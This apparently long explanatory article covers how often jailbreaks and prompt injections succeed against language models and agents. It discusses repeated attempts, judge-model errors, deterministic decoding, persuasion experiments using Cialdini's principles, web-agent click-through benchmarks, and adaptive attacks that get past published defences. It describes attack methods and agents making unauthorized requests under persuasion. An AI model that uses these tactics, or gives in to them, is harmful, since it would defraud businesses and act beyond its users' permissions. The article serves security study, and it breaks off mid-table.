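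The shop can also cut the attempts short. Suppose it notices each failed attempt with probability $d$ and then blocks the attacker for good. His chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 5%, his overall chance of success is 17%, even if he never gives up. Without detection, he would eventually succeed. Detection helps only if the shop can recognize him when he returns, and he may be able to avoid that by opening a new account.

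An indirect attacker may not have to repeat the attack himself. If he hides an injection on a web page and 10,000 people's assistants read it, a 1% success rate gives him about 100 victims. Each person makes only one request, so none of them would see repeated attempts.

### When the odds differ between attacks

The formula treats every attack as equally likely to succeed. If half of a set of attacks can never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, so trying each attack once has the same expected result as before. But after 100 attempts each, 87% of the attacks that can work will have succeeded at least once. That is 43% of the whole set, compared with 63% when every attack has a 1% chance.

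For a given average success rate, the any-of-k rate (the share of attacks that succeed at least once in k tries) is lower when some attacks are more likely to work than others. Attacks with an above-average chance gain little from it, because repetition would often have made them succeed anyway, while attacks with a below-average chance may fail on every try.

Real attacks differ a lot in their chance of success per attempt. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published tests of indirect injections against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when the testers repeated each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance, practically all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. About a fifth failed every time, so those attacks must have had a far smaller chance, or none.

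In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested DeepInception, an attack that hides a request in a science-fiction story, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The attack succeeded on 32% of requests when the model answered each request once and on 66% when it answered five times. If every request had had the same 32% chance of success on each answer, five answers would have raised the rate to 85%.

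Anyone who wants to predict the result of 1,000 attempts from a smaller test therefore has to estimate how $p$ varies. SABER, a method that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, does this by assuming that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. As Monteuuis and colleagues describe it, SABER can estimate the success rate for 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. If the distribution has shape parameters $a$ and $b$, the expected any-of-k rate is

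$$1-\frac{B(a,\,b+k)}{B(a,\,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. For large $k$, the share of requests that still hold out shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-a}$, which is much slower than the exponential decline for a single fixed $p$.

Such predictions depend heavily on the assumed shape. A beta distribution with $a=0.5$ and $b=49.5$ has an average of 1% and predicts that 43% of attacks succeed within 100 attempts, just like the half-and-half example. At 10,000 attempts it predicts 93%, while the half-and-half example stays at 50%. A beta distribution can't represent a group of attacks that never succeed, so it predicts that every attack will succeed given enough attempts. If a decoder discards unlikely tokens, some attacks may have no chance of succeeding, and a fitted curve would then overstate the risk from a very persistent attacker.

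### Sending the same request again

To separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording, Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests without changing them. They had Llama 2-7B answer each of 50 harmful requests from a standard test set 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. When the model gave one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 answers, a judge model found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The researchers also checked the answers informally by hand and estimated about 42%.

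A single round of testing can easily miss this, as a rough calculation shows. If all 50 requests had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts at each would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. Trying each request once would then produce no successes 71% of the time. The requests surely weren't all equally hard, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading a per-attempt rate from their result, but a first round with no successes was clearly weak evidence that later attempts would fail.

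Llama 2-7B dates from 2023 and is very small by today's standards, so its results are weak evidence about current commercial models. The researchers also didn't repeat the whole experiment. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They call this a hypothesis because some of the extra successes might be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as harmful answers.

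Larsen's study covers more requests and models, but with fewer repetitions. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a pseudo-random sequence). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got answers in more than one of the three categories.

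Some of those changes were only between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changing results fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text accounted for much of the instability. Larsen sorted requests into categories by keyword, and 89.3% of those for copyrighted text got unstable answers, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

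Llama 3.1 8B answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A single answer fell in the same category as the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases, so testing once would misclassify about 7.5% of requests. When a single answer was compared only with the five at its own temperature, the error was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.0. For a company that runs its assistant at one known temperature, the figure for that temperature is more relevant.

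Comparing one answer with the majority is useful for scoring a benchmark, but it understates an attacker's chance of success. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, a single test that records a refusal matches the majority and counts as correct. An attacker who repeats the request needs the model to comply only once.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. In 454 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied, and the typical combination among these would take about two attempts. This estimate covers only the easier targets, because it leaves out combinations where none of the 20 answers fully complied, including those that might succeed once in 100 attempts. It also pools results from different temperatures, but a customer of the shop can't choose the assistant's temperature.

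### Unreliable judges

Few researchers can read 70,000 answers, so they usually have another language model judge which attacks succeeded. That model can be wrong, and if it samples its verdicts, it can also give different verdicts on the same answer.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attack methods, including Best-of-N, on five open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They had a judge model assess each attack ten times and counted it as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The success rate of one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%.

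The drop came entirely from the judge, not from the attacks. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. If a borderline answer has a 90% chance of a "harmful" verdict each time, it gets ten in a row only 35% of the time, even though the answer never changes.

Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the rate under ten verdicts from 86% to 32% for Crescendo, an attack that works over several turns of conversation. These figures are rough. The main text describes a test set of only ten requests, so one changed result could move a rate by ten points. An appendix gives the number as 1,000, which would make the error margins far smaller, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

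Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate, since it can make the same mistake every time. Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. With 100 answers per request, the rate was 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier, and 50% using the judge model. The phrase check had counted incoherent text as a success because it contained no refusal. Another attack, which translated requests into less common languages, had a success rate of 96% using the phrase check and 2.7% using the judge model. In many cases, the model being attacked had only translated the request back into English.

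Repeating an attack gives the judge more chances to mistake a refusal for a success. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, independently each time. Over 100 refusals, by the any-of-k formula, the judge has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success that never happened. A study that repeats attacks therefore needs either a person to check the reported successes or a much more accurate judge than a study that tries each attack once.

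Larsen's judge made errors of this kind on both models he could check. When a model gave five identical replies to a request, the judge labelled them inconsistently in 0.2% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen also compared two judges on these models' answers. Counting only the answers on which both judges agreed reduced the share of requests with changing results from 26.8% to 17.5%, so a substantial share of the instability remained. Part of the drop reflects real variation in the models' behaviour, which also occurs on borderline answers.

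### At least once and every time

Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row, while Nguyen and colleagues looked for one success in 100 answers. If each independent attempt has probability $p$ of success, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows, while the chance that at least one succeeds rises.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
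|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | Practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |

An attack that works half the time therefore looks almost certain to succeed by the first measure and almost useless by the second. The shop should use the first measure if a customer can easily try again and one wrong payment is enough to do the damage. The second suits someone who needs the same result each time, such as an engineer who needs a dependable example to test a repair, or a criminal selling an attack to buyers who expect it to work.

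Many attackers fall between these cases. Someone who emails an injection to a company's finance director may get one chance before a suspicious employee reports the message. The single-attempt success rate matters most to this attacker, and the restructuring email's 50% would be alarmingly high.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between attacks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrote each request had a 64% success rate using up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception had a 32% success rate using only one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. They had also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the answer limit alone doesn't explain the reversal. Even so, a table of success rates that omits the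 number of attempts can rank attacks wrongly for an attacker who can make more or fewer attempts.

### Deterministic output

If randomness gives attackers extra chances, a developer might try to remove it. Thinking Machines Lab's method makes greedy decoding fully repeatable but slows the server. In the lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds with the deterministic software. Others have since reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that version's overhead at about 34%.

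A developer can get repeatable replies without giving up sampling. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the decoder's random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If the rest of the calculation is repeatable, a fixed seed makes the reply repeatable.

Either approach stops an attacker from gaining anything by resending the same message. If the assistant refuses the message once, it will refuse it every time, as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same. A tester also needs only one run to learn how the assistant handles a given input, and an engineer can reproduce a reported attack exactly and check that a fix stops it.

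But an attacker can always change the message. If 1% of the possible rewordings work on a deterministic assistant, an attacker who tries 100 of them at random still has a 63% chance of success. The formula is the same as before, except that $p$ is now the share of wordings that work. Rewording the message takes slightly more work than resending it, but Best-of-N shows that a program can do it.

Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably reduce the share of attacks that succeed. In Larsen's tests, the models complied with the fewest requests at the highest temperature, 1.0, although Larsen suspects that some answers had become too incoherent to help anyone. Monteuuis and colleagues varied the temperature of the models under attack from 0 to 1 and found that success rates changed by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

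*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism can make matters worse, because attackers can reliably repeat a successful attack. If an assistant's output is random, a message with a 1% success rate still fails 99 times out of 100 after the attacker has found it. On a deterministic assistant, a message that works once will keep working until somebody changes the assistant. The attacker can post it online, and everyone who copies it can get a refund. Similarly, the injection on a web page might affect every assistant that builds the same prompt, instead of one in 100. In practice, different users and instructions would make the prompts differ, so the injection would probably still fail on some assistants.

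Joshi and colleagues' second objection is that deterministic tests miss rare failures. This is a serious problem if a company tests its assistant with greedy decoding and then runs it at a temperature of 0.8, because the test shows only one reply to each message and customers may get others. If the live system also uses fully deterministic greedy decoding, the test result is correct for every exact prompt the company tried. The remaining risk is in prompts it didn't try, and repeating the old ones wouldn't reveal it.

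Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from semantic stability, meaning the outcome stays the same when the wording changes slightly. The shop mainly needs semantic stability. The assistant can say "sorry" in one reply and "I apologize" in another, as long as it refuses both times. Greedy decoding fixes the exact words for each prompt, but the assistant may still treat two versions of the same false story differently.

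The shop's own software could also undo the benefit. If it adds the date to every prompt, the man who returns tomorrow with the same story sends the model a new input, and even a deterministic assistant may give him a different answer.

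## Experiments on persuading models to comply

A customer who keeps resending a false story has a better chance of succeeding on each attempt if the story is convincing. Several research groups have tried to measure how much persuasion raises that chance, $p$.

### The Wharton experiment of 2026

The main evidence comes from 126,000 conversations that Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported in May 2026. They wanted to know if a model that reasons before it answers is harder to persuade, so they tested three models of that kind: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

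The researchers chose the regulated substances for the requests from US government lists of controlled drugs and chemicals. They grouped the entries by type and ran a pilot test on each entry. They then took one substance from each of six groups, using only substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. The six included a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant.

For each of Cialdini's seven principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar one that didn't. In the unity pair, for example, the question comes from the model's "sister" in one prompt and an unfamiliar woman in the other. Both scarcity prompts imitate a request from one computer program to another, but only the persuasive one includes a countdown to a reboot. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions make 252 combinations, and they ran each one 500 times.

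Another language model graded the answers as refusals, partial help (naming the chemicals but withholding details such as quantities) or full help. Two human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, and the model's grades had a correlation of about 0.73 with theirs. The compliance rates count partial help as well as full help, so they don't show how often persuasion produced a usable recipe.

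| Principle | Without persuasion | With persuasion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some were much larger than the average. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the question about the steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the user was presented as its sister rather than a stranger, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton.

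The 16-point average depends on two choices the researchers made. They picked substances for which the models complied only some of the time, which left room for compliance to rise. Persuasion might have no effect on a request that a model always refuses. They also adapted their tactics to the models. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when a newer model detected a persuasion tactic, so they hid the reboot countdown in a long list of boring information. The average was therefore measured with tactics from people who had learned what the models would detect, and a customer's first clumsy attempt might be less effective.

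### Persuasion compared with simply asking

The neutral prompts also differed from one another. The one for social proof, for instance, already mentioned that university courses commonly discuss the synthesis. The models complied with 19% to 57% of the neutral prompts, depending on the pair, although the models and substances were the same throughout. That 38-point range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

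In the example that Meincke and colleagues give for commitment, the neutral prompt is just the question. The models complied with the neutral commitment prompts 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The persuasive prompts for the six principles other than commitment achieved 46% on average, so an attacker using them would have done about as well overall by simply asking.

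The experiment still supports the premise that models respond to persuasion, because changing a stranger to a sister should make no difference to a model unaffected by social cues. But it is weaker evidence that attackers gain much by adding a persuasive story to a plain request. The story may make the model less likely to comply, and the social cue may only offset that effect.

Commitment is the exception, but its two versions are also the least closely matched. In the persuasive version, the model first answers a question about a related, easier substance and then gets the target question. It may comply to stay consistent with its earlier answer, or because the conversation already contains a similar procedure. The reciprocity prompts help a little to separate these explanations. In both versions of those prompts, the user supplied instructions for a related compound, yet compliance reached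 only 24% and 31%. A similar procedure in the prompt was therefore not enough by itself to produce high compliance, though it might have more effect when the model has written it.

### The weaker effect in newer models

The same group had found a much larger effect a year earlier. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The researchers now call this study preliminary.

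The test changed along with the models, so the results do not establish that newer models are less than half as open to persuasion. The later study used harder requests, new prompts and a three-level grading scale instead of yes or no. Some of the neutral prompts in 2025 may also have discouraged compliance and so exaggerated the effect of persuasion. In the authority pair, the promise that the model would help came from a famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and from a man with no knowledge of AI in the neutral one. In the social proof pair, the neutral prompt included the claim that only 8% of models had complied.

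A pilot study in the same preprint gives a fairer comparison, because it used the same set-up on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family. It combined seven requests with seven principles, making 49 cases. GPT-4o always complied without persuasion in 12 of them and never complied, with or without it, in another 10. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Since compliance couldn't rise in the first 12 cases and didn't in the next 10, the average rise over all 49 was at most about 6 points. For GPT-4o mini, the rise was 28 points in a set of 70,000 conversations that covered additional insults and drugs, so the larger model clearly resisted these particular prompts better.

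The rise of 16 points in 2026 is larger than GPT-4o's 6, although the 2026 models are newer. The researchers had rewritten the prompts and chosen requests where compliance had room to rise, so the larger rise doesn't mean that models became easier to persuade again, and the three numbers can't be read as a trend.

Reasoning may help models resist persuasion. While testing the liking prompts, Meincke and colleagues saw a model write in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". But persuasion still worked on models with reasoning enabled, and attackers can make their appeals subtler, as the researchers did. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. None of the three models tested was its maker's strongest, so the study doesn't show how larger ones would have responded.

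### Rewriting requests to be persuasive

Persuasion was known to work on language models before the Wharton group's experiments. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) listed persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. The list has forty techniques in thirteen strategies, according to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a later classification of jailbreaks. The techniques go well beyond Cialdini's principles and include storytelling, misrepresentation and logical argument. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) reports that logical argument was the most effective technique in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

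Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam took 520 harmful requests from a standard test set and had a model without safety training rewrite each one seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. They sent the rewrites to six open models and counted a request as successful if any of its seven versions worked, but they tried the original request only once.

This gave the persuasive versions an advantage unrelated to persuasion. To show how large it could be, the last column below uses the any-of-k formula to estimate the original request's success rate if it had also had seven independent attempts. The estimate assumes that every request had the same odds of success, and unequal odds would make the rate lower.

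| Model | Original, one attempt | Any of seven persuasive versions | Original, seven attempts (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 30% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 66% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 29% | 5% |

The additional attempts could account for the whole increase for Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but not for Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, where the rewriting must have helped. The principles may not be the reason it helped, because a rewrite can also change the apparent purpose of a request. One published rewrite turned a request for a tool to get round government censorship into an appeal to fight for online freedom. A neutral rewrite of each request would have made a better comparison.

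The models also differed in which principles worked best. Scarcity had the largest influence overall, but authority came first for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and last for Llama 3. Commitment ranked fifth or sixth of seven for every model, although it was the strongest principle in both Wharton studies. The Wharton researchers had obtained a first answer from the model, while a single rewritten message can only mention commitment. Rankings of principles therefore depend as much on how researchers turn them into prompts as on the models.

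### Persuasion over several turns

*Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one model tries to persuade another in a conversation of up to four turns. A search program chose among 18 kinds of influence for each turn, while another component kept the attacker's role and invented situation consistent. Across six models and 80 harmful requests from a standard test set, the attack succeeded 79.2% of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, with GPT-5.1 at 58.8%.

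Conversations that appeared successful averaged 2.46 messages per request, but this figure counts only the conversation that the search selected for each request. The program could try up to 24 strategies per request before selecting one. The 79.2% success rate is therefore closer to an any-of-k rate, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, than to the chance that a single persuasive conversation succeeds. DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

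Chen and colleagues then removed one family of influences at a time and attacked GLM-4.7 again. The attack succeeded on 75.0% of requests with every family included, 56.2% without the family that made the request look like a concrete task, and 57.5% without promises of a benefit. Removing appeals to legitimacy and authority raised the rate slightly, to 77.5%, a difference of two requests out of 80. The researchers describe these results as behavioural, not causal, since the search can make up for a missing influence by using others.

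### Web pages and other agents

In all these experiments, a successful attack only made a model write something. Persuading an agent can also make it act, and the persuader need not be the user. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They placed persuasive text with a button or link in a field that an ordinary user could edit, such as the event's address. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link, which led to a site standing in for the attacker's.

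Each of the 35 texts combined one of Cialdini's principles with one of five known jailbreak methods, and every text was tested with every task. Across six models and 3,780 runs, the agents clicked in 25% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 13% and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. Llama 4 Maverick had a fairly low rate of 17%, but it completed only 22% of its tasks even without an attack, so its low rate may be due to limited ability.

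Each principle appeared in 540 runs. By the published counts, texts using social proof worked in 32% of their runs and those using unity in 18%. Every text used some principle, so the results don't show how many clicks a button with neutral text would have received. The kind of button or link mattered more than the choice of principle. In a direct comparison on one email task, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. The other two models in that comparison clicked 46% and 6%.

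Mentioning the user's task also helped the attacker. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the words and raised the success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. These tests were small, with 35 texts per task and model. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), another study of web agents, reports a similar result. The most effective tactics it compares were forged steps that seemed to belong to the agent's task and text that seemed to come from a trusted organization. Social proof and urgency were less effective.

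*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) argues that most benchmarks for agents test resistance to injected instructions and neglect manipulation through natural conversation. Unlike text on a page, an attacker in a conversation can reply when the agent hesitates. The study tests agents in manipulative conversations and measures the result in executed tool calls and money lost.

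*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) comes closest to the Wharton method. In its experiments, one agent coordinates work on a briefing, and a hostile agent urges it to request the document's release, which the user hasn't approved. In the persuasive version, the hostile agent claims that the agents' earlier agreement to prepare the briefing supports the release. In the neutral version, it asks the other agent to review the proposal on its merits. The facts, the earlier agreement and the user's permissions are the same in both.

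Unauthorized requests rose from 26 out of 60 (43.3%) without the appeal to 58 out of 60 (96.7%) with it. The appeal turned proper behaviour into an unauthorized request in 32 pairs and did the reverse in none. The agent got the facts of the briefing right every time, so a test of its accuracy would have missed the problem.

However, an invitation to review a proposal on its merits may itself make a model more careful, which would widen the gap. In another 60 runs without an earlier agreement, the agent made an unauthorized request every time. The agreement, which included a promise to verify claims only with evidence, may therefore have restrained the agent until the hostile agent misrepresented it. This would differ from the usual foot-in-the-door effect, in which a small commitment makes a larger one more likely. Boots cautions that the whole preceding conversation differs in this last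 comparison, so it can't isolate the cause.

Boots found no effect of claimed authority, but his test could hardly have shown one. The agent requested the release without the user's approval in all 60 runs, whether or not the hostile agent claimed a title, so a title could not have raised the rate. The agent never accepted unsupported facts in either version. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so the size of the commitment effect may differ in the models that companies use.

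### Three explanations

Meincke and colleagues suggest two reasons why persuasion works on models. Human writing contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and making exceptions for relatives, and a model trained on it may learn that such cues tend to precede compliance. Developers then train models on human ratings, and raters tend to reward polite, cooperative answers. A third possibility is that persuasive text makes a request look more legitimate, so the model misjudges the request rather than giving in to pressure. All three explanations can be true, since the first two would explain how a model became susceptible to persuasion and the third would explain what triggers it.

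Two of the Wharton researchers told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This is some evidence that models learn the tendency from human writing, which has many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following AIs. But a model might also have good reason to give more weight to what people want.

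A better test would use a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to be helpful or refuse requests. Researchers could compare the probability it assigns to a compliant reply when a request comes from a stranger and when the same request comes from a sister. If compliance is more likely for the sister, training on human text is enough to produce the effect. Repeating the comparison after each later stage of training would show whether the effect grows as the model is trained to produce replies that raters prefer. The Wharton researchers tested only finished models, so their results can't separate the influence of human text from that of this later training.

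*When helpfulness backfires*, a study of false medical information, uses a method that could isolate agreeableness. It asks models to write a letter telling people to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent because of new side effects, which makes no sense because the two are the same drug. A second version of the prompt explicitly allows the model to refuse. A model that refuses only with this permission could probably recognize the problem without it, and complied with the first prompt to be agreeable. Adding the same permission to both prompts in a Wharton pair would show whether it also weakens persuasion.

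The clicks on the copied websites interrupted the user's task, so agreeableness towards the user doesn't easily explain them. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models identify a speaker partly by how a text sounds, so an agent may treat a commanding notice on a page as if the user had written it.

The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. Legitimacy would explain why forged steps work better when they resemble the agent's task, and why the Wharton models complied so often when a neutral prompt mentioned university courses. It doesn't explain why a sister or a reboot should help, since neither makes a drug recipe more appropriate. Chen and colleagues' attack also did no worse without its appeals to legitimacy.

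To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary the social cue and the justification separately. At the shop, they could write four versions of a refund request, with and without a courier's damage report and with and without a claim to be the manager's friend. Only the report is relevant to the refund. If only the report raises the chance of a refund, the assistant is weighing reasons, even if the report is forged. If the claim of friendship also raises it, the assistant is responding to something other than legitimacy.

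*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* uses part of this design, combining unsafe medical instructions with six kinds of pressure, including authority, urgency and threats. The study is modelled on Stanley Milgram's experiments on human obedience and covers more than 10 million model outputs. A doctor's authority might make an instruction look legitimate, but a threat shouldn't, so comparing their effects could help show whether models comply because they treat the instruction as legitimate.

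Boots's experiment also comes close, because the user's permissions never change. But the hostile agent claims that the agreement covers the release, and the other agent may have believed it. He could test this with an appeal that admits the agreement doesn't cover the release and asks the agent to go along anyway. Boots also found that showing the agent where each report came from raised unauthorized requests under attack from 47.5% to 76.25%. The accurate source information apparently made an improper request look more official.

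The answer would affect what a developer should do. If the shop's assistant pays because it believes a false damage report, the shop can check reports with the courier. But more information about the lamp will not help if the assistant pays because a customer says they are friends.

### Persuasion combined with repetition

Suppose the two averages from the 2026 Wharton study were the odds for a single attempt. Three independent attempts would then succeed at least once 73% of the time without persuasion and 88% with it:

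$$1-(1-0.353)^3 \approx 0.73 \qquad 1-(1-0.513)^3 \approx 0.88$$

The averages don't justify this calculation, because they combine models, substances and prompts with different success rates. Based on the overall averages alone, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds could be between 35% and 73% without persuasion, and between 51% and 88% with it. The lower limits apply if each request either always succeeds or never does. Applying the formula to each principle's average separately lowers the upper limits to 69% and 82%, and differences between models and substances would lower them further.

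The 2025 study allows a better estimate because Meincke and colleagues published a compliance rate for every combination of request, principle and prompt version. Each rate comes from 1,000 conversations in which the replies could vary by chance, so it approximates the probability that a single attempt with that prompt will succeed. The rates vary widely between prompts. GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine 0.7% of the time when asked directly, but 99.9% of the time when the user first praised humanity and politely asked for a favour. The prompt with the higher rate was the neutral version in the pair used to test liking.

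| GPT-4o mini | Without persuasion | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one attempt | 33% | 72% |
| Three attempts, calculated from the average | 70% | 98% |
| Three attempts, calculated for each prompt and then averaged | 51% | 90% |

Using the average greatly overstates how effective three attempts would be. It also understates the importance of persuasion, giving a gap of 28 points between the columns when the true gap is about 39. Many neutral prompts had almost no chance of success, so repeating them three times achieved little, while most of the persuasive ones were already likely to work. An attacker with few attempts would do better to improve the message than to resend one that is very unlikely to work.

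These figures assume that he starts a new conversation each time, because a model that has already recognized his tactic may be harder to persuade.

None of these experiments directly compares repeated persuasion with repeated plain requests. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam allowed several attempts only for the persuasive versions, and Chen and colleagues changed the strategy as they searched. Korgul and colleagues ran their full set once, at temperature zero. When they repeated 120 of the tests three times, the overall success rate changed by less than 3%, but different attacks could have succeeded each time. The 2026 Wharton data could provide this comparison, since the researchers ran every prompt 500 times. Counting each prompt's successes separately would show how much repetition adds for these three models.

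## Testing by red teams and public competitions

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers wrote the prompts in advance, but a customer who wants a refund for an undamaged lamp can change his story each time the assistant refuses. To test a system against attackers who adapt in this way, companies use red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf. The term comes from war games, in which the red team plays the enemy.

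### From finding a flaw to estimating a rate

Suppose the shop's website displays each order at an address ending in the order number, and a customer can read a stranger's order by changing that number. A penetration tester, paid by the shop to find such flaws, would write down the steps, and anyone who followed them would see the stranger's order too. After the developer fixed the page, the tester could confirm the fix by repeating the steps once.

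A red-team tester rarely gets a clear finding from a shop's AI assistant. She might send it a false story about a manager's approval 200 times and get three refunds. Sending the story once more after a repair would tell her almost nothing, because it would probably have failed without the repair too. She can report a success rate, here 1.5%, but that figure means little unless she also states who the attacker was, how many attempts he had and what counted as a success.

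The security firm NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by one of its managers of penetration testers, describes a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its system prompt. Its developers tested it with known jailbreaks and were satisfied. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation on a familiar trick that the tests didn't include. The article doesn't name the company, so the story only illustrates the problem.

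According to NVISO, conventional tests assume that a tester can define the right output for each input, the program behaves the same way every time, its logic is in the source code and its security boundaries are explicit. Systems built on language models break most of these assumptions. NVISO recommends setting bounds on the system's behaviour and testing whether it stays within them, instead of just adding more test prompts. Conventional tests still work for the ordinary code around the model, such as login checks and request limits.

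This advice is easiest to follow when code can check the bound. The shop's tester can tell from the payment log whether the assistant ever refunded more than £50. If the bound is "don't reveal personal data", somebody still has to judge each reply.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers of defences have often tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for a particular defence. The study led Willison to call fixed examples almost useless. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences changed the prompt, three retrained the model, four added a filter, and two relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. The originally reported attack success rates were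 near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the system's response and uses the most promising texts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which token changes would make the forbidden output more likely. The researchers found these unreliable and used them on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is itself a language model, trained to produce more texts like those that scored well. Search keeps a pool of texts and has a language model rewrite the better ones based on the system's replies. For the fourth method, the researchers recruited people.

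An attacking model can improve suddenly during training. Against Data Sentinel, one of the defences with a secret check, the model's first attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and it quickly refined them until it got past the defence.

The clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a tool's output can contain a prompt injection. The fixed attack used one of AgentDojo's own templates, while the adaptive attack was a search that could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the share of 80 scenarios (fewer for Protect AI) in which each attack succeeded.

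| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
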